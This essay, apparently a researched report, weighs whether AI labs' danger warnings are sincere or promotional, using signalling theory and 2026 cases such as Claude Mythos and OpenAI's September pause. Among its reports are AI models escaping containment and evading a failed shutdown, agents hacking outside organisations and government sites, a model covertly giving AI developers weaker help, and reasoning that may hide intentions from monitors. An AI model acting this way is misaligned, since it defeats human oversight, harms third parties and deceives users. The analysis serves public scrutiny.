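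*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, blamed inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing materials, and reported a new replication that did find an effect of time. The dispute concerns only the explanation, and the warnings could still backfire for some other reason. But the main argument for expecting the result to hold elsewhere is now much weaker.

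Warnings may also attract people to something by making it seem forbidden, which researchers call the forbidden-fruit effect. Two common explanations are that people want to reassert their freedom when somebody restricts it, and that they value things more when they are hard to get. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, reviewed the earlier experiments and found that most had detected the effect. In one, Simmons (1992) gave 65 British college students a list of nine rock albums and told some of them that one was the only album "declared legally obscene in Great Britain". Those students ranked that album as more attractive than the other students did. Bushman and Stack (1996) also found the effect among 360 American students who read short descriptions of invented films.

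Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the materials were responsible, because the students had learned little about each film or album and the warnings were hard to miss. Bushman and Stack had printed theirs in capital letters between asterisks. So Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren the real covers of films and games, with age and content symbols of the usual size. The age symbols made no difference. Covers with content warnings scored 5.94 out of 10 for attractiveness and covers without them scored 6.08, a difference that could be due to chance. Among children aged 9 to 11, the warnings made the products clearly less attractive. Even the more rebellious and thrill-seeking pupils showed no forbidden-fruit effect.

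The evidence on trigger warnings, which tell people that material may distress them, is also mixed. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Those who saw a trigger warning rarely avoided the material. The lead author, Victoria Bridgland, suggested that warnings can make material more tempting, but the diaries cannot show whether the same people would have been less interested without a warning.

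An announcement about a withheld AI model is more like Simmons's obscene album than a small symbol on a game. The warning is the headline, the public knows little else about the product, and most people cannot have it. If a forbidden-fruit effect exists anywhere, it is likely to exist here. But people can find an album attractive without spending anything, while a business that buys an AI system has to pay for it and answer for what it does. None of these experiments measured how such buyers respond.

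### When an AI lab gives the warning

A lab's warning counts as speech against interest only for people who think danger hurts sales. Someone who expects companies to play down their products' risks, as tobacco companies did, will be surprised to hear one call its own model dangerous, and may conclude the danger is real. Someone who expects AI companies to exaggerate what their products can do will hear the same announcement as more exaggeration. Both people reason as the students did in the experiments of Walster and Eagly, but they start from different beliefs about what the company wants.

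The kind of danger matters too. Anthropic said that Mythos was dangerous because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a skill that some customers would pay for. OpenAI halted the roll-out of its model in September 2026 because the model might exceed a user's instructions or misreport what it had done, which few customers want. OpenAI's warning should sound more sincere, unless readers suspect that the company was also hinting at how capable its model was.

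Some evidence suggests that warnings about AI's faults can lower people's opinion of it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment on using chatbots for health questions. Messages about the risks reduced trust in the chatbots but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on one. One participant concluded that AI "can not be trusted". Another took an example about privacy to mean that an AI was "able to pull a real person's medical records", so a warning about a risk can also leave someone with a stronger impression of what AI can do. The evidence for that second effect is one person's comment, and the experiment measured trust rather than sales.

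Frequent warnings may also stop surprising people. The first AI company to call its own product dangerous defied the stereotype of its industry. By 2026 several had done so repeatedly, and many readers had come to expect alarming announcements from AI companies. Peters and colleagues' finding would then imply that a lab might gain more trust by admitting that a model was less impressive than people thought, or by backing its warning with an action that a mere promoter would not take.

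Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close, but none seems to have given people the same AI warning under different names:

- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) assigned AI experts at random to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article that did not mention existential risk. Each text had a different author, so any difference in response could come from the argument or from the name.
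- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) rewrote articles about AI to make it sound less human, for example by changing "the model thinks about the problem" to "the model processes the problem". One of the articles was Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude wrote a blackmail message. The experiment varied the wording and not the source.
- *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) warned people before they talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views, and in one study also told some of them its specific motives. This is close to persuasion knowledge, but the persuader was the chatbot, and it was not warning anyone about AI.

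Hovland and Weiss's design would suit the missing experiment well. Researchers could show everyone the same warning about a withheld model, but attribute it to the lab that built the model for some readers, and to a rival lab or a university for others. They could also tell some readers that earlier warnings had driven customers away from the lab, and others that they had attracted new ones. Researchers should ask separately how dangerous people thought the model was, how capable they thought it was and whether they would pay to use it, because a warning under the lab's own name might fail to convince readers of the danger and still convince them that the model was worth buying.

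## What would an honest warner do that a promoter would not?

People who cannot inspect a withheld AI model can still watch what its maker does. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the general problem of a well-informed source that may want to mislead the people who have to act on its claims. Their theories suggest when those people should give the claims some belief and when they should wait for the source to act.

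### When words are enough

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then makes a decision that affects both. The more closely their interests match, the more the receiver can learn. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can tell the whole truth and the receiver can believe it. If they want opposite things, the receiver learns nothing, which economists call babbling.

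When the interests of a sender and a receiver partly match, the receiver can trust the sender's rough claims but not exact ones. Suppose a model's danger can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the lab always wants the public's estimate to be 10 points too high. The public can't trust an exact figure, because the lab would add 10 to it. If the public subtracted 10, the lab would add 20.

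But the lab can still honestly choose between the words "low" and "high", as long as everyone takes "low" to mean below 30. The public will then guess 15 when it hears "low" and 65 when it hears "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. A lab whose model is at exactly 30 would like the public to guess 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it does not care which word it uses. It prefers "low" for a safer model and "high" for a more dangerous one. If the lab wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the public would learn nothing from its choice of word.

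Readers may have reason to believe a lab's broad claim that a model is unusually dangerous, even if they doubt any exact figure it gives. Critics who dismiss every AI warning as marketing in effect assume that labs want to exaggerate a great deal. They may be right, but frightening people without limit would invite bans and lawsuits, so a lab presumably wants less than the maximum alarm.

### When an action tells people more

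A costly signal is an action that is too expensive to be worth taking unless the sender's claim is true. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. Suppose a degree raises a worker's lifetime pay by $50,000, and earning it costs an able student $30,000 in money and effort but a weaker student $70,000. Only the able student will bother, so employers can infer ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful. If it cost everyone $30,000, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it. The signal works because it costs a pretender more, whatever the amount. Speech against interest persuades people in a similar way, because the speaker appears to lose by it.

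To compare warnings with costly precautions, suppose 300 of 1,000 new models are dangerous. Companies warn about 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones. They take a costly precaution with 60% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones.

| What the company does | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a warning | 270 | 420 | 39% |
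| Gives no warning | 30 | 280 | 10% |
| Takes the costly precaution | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| Does not take it | 120 | 630 | 16% |

Before the company does anything, the chance that its model is dangerous is 30%. A warning raises it only to 39%, because companies with harmless models warn so often. The precaution raises it to 72%. Silence is more informative than a warning here, because a company that gains from warnings rarely stays silent. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

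### When a good record helps

An audience can also judge a source by its record. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. A source becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. But a dishonest source can do the same until a lie would gain it more than keeping its reputation would.

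If being believed is worth $10 million to a source over the coming years, the source loses by telling a lie that earns $2 million and destroys all trust, but gains if the lie earns $50 million. A record of honesty is therefore most informative when the source still needs people's trust and has little to gain from lying now. A lab that has reported small faults honestly for years deserves some credit, but less in the month of a large share offering. Labs' records on catastrophe warnings are also short, because it is too early to check most of them.

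### Seven tests

These models suggest looking for actions that would cost a promoter more than an honest warner. None of the following tests is conclusive.

| Test | Why a promoter might fail it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives up revenue. | A promoter loses sales without avoiding any disaster. | Scarcity may increase later demand, as critics suspected with Claude Mythos. |
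| Outside testers get real access. | They may find that the company has exaggerated. | The company usually chooses the testers and can end their access. |
| The claim is specific enough to fail. | A vague claim is safer for someone who is making it up. | The company may choose a claim that only it can check. |
| The company publishes its error rates. | Errors make both its product and its warnings look worse. | The company decides what counts as an error, and may never notice some of them. |
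| The company fixes its conditions in advance. | A promoter wants to be free to sound the alarm when it suits. | The company can rewrite the conditions. |
| The company holds rivals and itself to the same standard. | A promoter wants rules that hurt only its rivals. | A market leader can propose rules that it already meets. |
| The warning came before the financial interest. | The warner had nothing to sell at the time. | An old belief can be wrong, or too general to support a new claim. |

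Outside testing can make a warning more credible than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a source can withhold information but cannot lie. When a source could easily show its evidence, refusing counts against it. AI labs have a better excuse than most for withholding evidence, since details of how a model attacks computers could help attackers, but they could still show them to testers in private.

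Dario Amodei does well on the last test. Alexander quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, already feared that companies would race to develop AI and neglect safety. He can't have invented that fear to sell Anthropic's shares, because Anthropic did not exist yet. But people who expect AI to be extremely powerful are also more likely to start AI companies, so the belief may have led to the financial interest. A general fear of a race also doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous.

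### Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause. According to Alexander, the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. He later started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

Someone who thought AI risk was a sales story would have had little reason to put $2 million at stake for the freedom to talk about it. Kokotajlo's refusal is therefore strong evidence that he was sincere, as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is for Coxon. The strength of that evidence depends on what Kokotajlo stood to lose when he decided, whether or not he lost it. But the refusal is weak evidence that 80% is the right figure. People also refuse such clauses because they are angry with an employer, and the founder of a nonprofit gains standing by being believed.

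Other former employees who signed the clause had promised not to criticise OpenAI, so their silence doesn't show that they were satisfied with its safety work.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the system meant to keep it off the internet and used it to question an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept running until an employee stopped it by hand two and a half hours later.

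OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported these details from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November.

The pause set back OpenAI's work, since the company said it would start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's new security standards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that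 customers would not pay for this. All these figures are OpenAI's own, and it did not put a price on the delays.

But a company that cared only about its image might have paused too. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Lawmakers were already pressing AI labs to slow down. The pause also left OpenAI's existing business largely unaffected, and the company held its developer conference during the pause, on 29 September.

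Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out that OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing training could free computing power for customers, though nobody has shown that OpenAI paused for that reason.

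Outsiders could not observe the pause directly and had only OpenAI's word for when it happened, so they could hardly use this sacrifice to judge the company. OpenAI announced the pause about five days after the date it later gave for the start. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October, a day after OpenAI announced it and about three weeks after the pause had ended.

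### What the pause left to OpenAI's judgement

After the pause, OpenAI said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, and 35 seconds is much faster than two and a half hours, but so far the figure comes only from OpenAI. The 15-minute alert is limited because it describes an escape that the monitoring caught. The share of escapes that the monitoring misses would be more useful, but OpenAI's August announcement did not give it.

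The monitoring partly relies on a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that such reasoning does not always reflect what a model is trying to do. OpenAI told reporters that it had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Publishing the monitoring's miss rate would help outsiders judge whether this had worked.

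The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that labs set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if safeguards are missing. OpenAI did set some conditions in advance. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "Critical" capability needs adequate safeguards even during development. But an internal group only recommends those safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice.

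In August OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It tightened its monitoring and, in the same announcement, said it would revise its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a sensible reason to update it, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for updates as a normal part of such policies. But a rule binds a company less if the company can rewrite it just as it starts to matter.

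The condition for ending the September pause was looser. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to OpenAI. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to document their safety measures before continuing such training. OpenAI called full safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, an "aspirational north star".

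The same questions apply to OpenAI's rivals. In August Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. By late September, according to TechSpot, it had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Anyone who thinks OpenAI was right to pause has reason to ask why Anthropic did not need to.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common rules for all labs. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a lab would need to pass it. Until OpenAI specifies them, nobody can tell whether the rules would constrain OpenAI as much as its competitors.

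### When a sacrifice pays for itself

A company may give something up because it expects to get more back. Altman said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought it was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. That confidence is valuable to a company that sells AI, so the shift could have been a good investment even for someone who did not believe in the danger.

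A company that is indifferent to safety can gain from acting as though it cares, as long as outsiders think it might. Economists have studied similar behaviour in other markets. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that a firm may sensibly fight early competitors at a loss, because a reputation for fighting deters later ones. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) examined how a little uncertainty about a player's motives can make a reputation worth building, including one for benevolence.

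In the example of 1,000 models, companies took the costly precaution with only 10% of the harmless ones. If a reputation for safety became so valuable that they took it with 40%, the models with the precaution would include 280 harmless ones and still 180 dangerous ones. The chance of danger would then be 39%, the same as after a warning alone, so the public would learn no more from the precaution than from a warning, even though the precaution would cost as much as before.

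This objection shows that cost alone can't prove sincerity, but a company that benefits from caution may still be sincere. A reputation for safety is worth more to a company whose safeguards work, because one that only pretends is likely to lose that reputation at its next accident. This gives honest companies an advantage only if outsiders find out about accidents. They learned of one possible case in September, when the outside evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed it.

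### The three dismissals

OpenAI had also asked METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* gave the company's explanation. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

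ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both sides' accounts on 9 October. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had done. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

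The public facts fit both accounts. A lab that takes security seriously has to act when staff mishandle secrets, but one that wants to control what investigators learn could give the same explanation. The researchers also have reputations to defend. OpenAI could help outsiders decide by naming the rules it thinks the three researchers broke and letting METR describe its contacts with them. Even if OpenAI's account is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell investigators, which would make outside testing less useful.

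The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow independent safety monitors inside the company. Outsiders will find it easier to check whether OpenAI does that than to establish why it dismissed the three.

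## Was the restricted release of Claude Mythos caution or promotion?

Claude Mythos is a better case than GPT-2 for judging a lab's warning, because Anthropic said the model had a specific skill that outsiders could test. Their tests largely confirmed that it was unusually good at attacking software. It is less clear how much the restricted release protected anyone, and Anthropic also stood to gain from it commercially.

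### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let attackers crash a machine remotely. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had already fixed both.

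After finding a flaw, an attacker must still work out how to exploit it. In Anthropic's technical post of the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Mythos was much better at this than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times.

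Anthropic gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, which anyone can read and is often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

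The announcement, like the one for GPT-2, does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". Anthropic wrote, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but added that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic therefore planned a later public release from the start, which weakens Marcus's complaint about "Scare, hype, release."

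*Overview*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction. That policy sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic restricted the release because of the model's hacking skills. The decision may have been sensible, but Anthropic can't claim it was following a rule it had set in advance.

### "Fear-based marketing"

Two weeks later, in the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), Sam Altman called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to building a bomb and then telling people "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported the accusation, and Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him more fully. The $100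 million was in fact the value of the usage Anthropic was giving away, although free usage can also win customers.

Altman runs a competitor, and OpenAI had restricted one of its own models a week before the podcast. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer limits on security work, which OpenAI offered first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. But OpenAI kept the ordinary GPT-5.4 on general sale and planned to admit thousands of individual defenders to its wider access programme by verifying their identities. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This is a reasonable objection to Glasswing, where Anthropic chose the partners, though it also serves OpenAI's interest in selling to as many people as possible.

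In comments reposted by the AI Now Institute, its chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate, which is how often the model reports a flaw that isn't real. She added that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while it "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Another expert quoted there, Ajder, disagreed that this was security theatre and thought the claims seemed substantial.

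Other critics also asked about errors. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called the published examples a "highlight reel" and warned that a model that also raises thousands of false alarms would need skilled people to sort through them. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* found no count of software flaws in the model's 244-page system card. Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch because the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on 198 manual reviews.

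Carlini and colleagues report that outside contractors gave a flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of those 198 reviews. But Anthropic had filtered the reports before the contractors saw them, partly by asking Mythos itself whether each flaw was real and interesting. The 89% therefore shows only how well the model rated a selected group of flaws, which does not answer Khlaaf's question.

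The restriction could also have been good for business even if Anthropic's concern was genuine. A bank or software company that spends months checking its code with Mythos may go on paying for it, and companies without access have a reason to want it. In early June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic also filed confidentially to go public. We can't tell from this why Anthropic restricted the model, but Altman was right that the decision was useful marketing.

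### What outside testers found

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tested Mythos soon after the announcement and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

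The institute also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. By mid-May, a newer version had completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

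These simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured skill at exploiting flaws, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

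Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. The increase could reflect a better model or $100 million of free use, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them for as long.

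The partners' own reports were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These partners had been offered free use of the model, and some sell security products, so they aren't neutral either.

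The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, were less impressed. Of the five flaws Mythos reported in curl, only one was real, and its severity was low. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than the AI tools they had already used. This supports the complaint in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that journalists uncritically repeated the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. But the complaint doesn't cover exploiting flaws, where the evidence for a large improvement is much stronger.

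### Did defenders get a head start?

Anthropic argued for caution mainly because a restricted release would let defenders fix important software before similar models became widely available. This works only if defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers find them. Tal Kollender, founder of the security company Remedio, doubted that they could, and told Fortune (2026) that a tool like Mythos was an "incredibly expensive alarm" if companies couldn't keep up with the repairs.

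Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated them on 2 November:

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
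| Reported flaws that maintainers had fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

(The November figures include flaws found by several Claude models. The number of possible flaws in May comes from Anthropic's progress report of the same date.)

In that progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that people could not check and fix flaws as fast as Mythos found them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The share of flaws fixed by May was low partly because maintainers had had only a few weeks, but seven in eight reported flaws were still not known to be fixed in November.

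Large companies that could repair their own software did better. Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws by the time of the progress report, and Palo Alto Networks had released an update with more than five times its usual number of fixes. The head start therefore seems to have helped the partners a good deal, and volunteer-run projects much less.

The time gained by restricting Mythos was also short, because Anthropic had no control over OpenAI's models. In February the AI Security Institute had estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

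### Claude Fable 5

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. Eighteen days later it released such a model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position.

The public model, Claude Fable 5, differed from a new restricted model, Mythos 5, only in its safeguards. Separate programs checked users' requests and passed those about subjects such as hacking and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. VKTR reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

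The release was at least partly consistent with the April warning because Anthropic had blocked the skill it had warned about, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explained. The May report had also promised a general release "in the near future", so the safeguards may have been nearly ready. Still, outsiders had little way to tell whether the safeguards had improved enough in eighteen days or Anthropic had become more willing to accept the risk.

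Within hours, researchers found a different problem in the model's 319-page system card. When Fable 5 detected that someone was developing advanced AI models, it deliberately gave weaker help, which according to the card was "not visible to the user". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic defended the limit as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most likely to break its terms.

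AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy had greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who had defended OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's.

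By the next day Anthropic had agreed to make the limit visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologised. The company had disclosed the limit, but where few customers would look. This episode is better evidence for the sceptics than the Mythos restriction, because the hidden limit applied to people who might compete with Anthropic and who would not have known they were getting worse answers. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had built much of its public identity on putting safety first.

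### Harm by late 2026

In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the security company VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, that people had discovered with AI tools and entered in the main public catalogue. Infosecurity Magazine noted in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that this was about the same as the rate for all flaws. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, concluded that attacks using AI had become more visible in the first half of the year but mostly added to existing methods.

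These figures don't show that the April warning was wrong. They cover less than three months after the announcement, and attackers who find a flaw with AI have no reason to report it to a public catalogue. Anthropic had also kept the model away from most potential attackers, which may have kept the rate of harm low.

The restriction also did nothing about accidents inside the labs, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has continued to widen access for defenders. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

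### Four tests

The revenue Anthropic gave up is weak evidence of either caution or promotion, because nobody outside the company can add up its gains and losses. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for nine weeks and offered its partners up to $100 million of free use. But it calculated that sum at its own prices, which may be well above what the computing cost it. It could also charge the partners later, and the attention may have brought in other customers.

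The release mostly passed the test of outside access. The AI Security Institute, a public body, published results that included the model's failures. Around 50 partners also used Mythos on their own software, where they could see for themselves whether it worked. But Anthropic still decided who got access, and independent sceptics such as Khlaaf had to rely on other people's reports.

Anthropic's warning was specific about the model's skill but not about the danger. Anthropic named some of the flaws it had found. For others that it could not safely describe, it published a code calculated from a written description of the flaw. It promised to publish each description within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the developer, so that anyone could check that it matches the code.

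That openness let outsiders find mistakes. About five months into the project, VulnCheck researcher Garrity noticed that Anthropic's summary counted 421 fixed flaws while its detailed list showed only 202 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The warning about harm was much vaguer. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", without saying how much damage it expected or by when, so almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

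The April launch documents did not answer Khlaaf's question about false positives, but Anthropic has largely answered it since. In May it reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 possible flaws that Mythos rated as serious and found that 90.6% were real. By November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws of all kinds and confirmed 94.2%. But they had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this independent check.

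The model's severity ratings were less reliable. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a software maintainer, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The reviewers in May had confirmed only 62.4% of the supposedly serious flaws as both real and serious. If that rate held for all 6,202 flaws that Mythos had rated as serious in open-source software by then, nearly 3,900 would be real and serious, which would still support Anthropic's claim of "thousands".

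## Do warnings of catastrophe help the companies that give them?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Coxon anticipated suspicion by saying, "This is not a marketing stunt."

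*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies Evan Hubinger as Anthropic's lead for alignment science, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

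The following weekend Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on labs to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading lab, having labs in democratic countries agree on common limits, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

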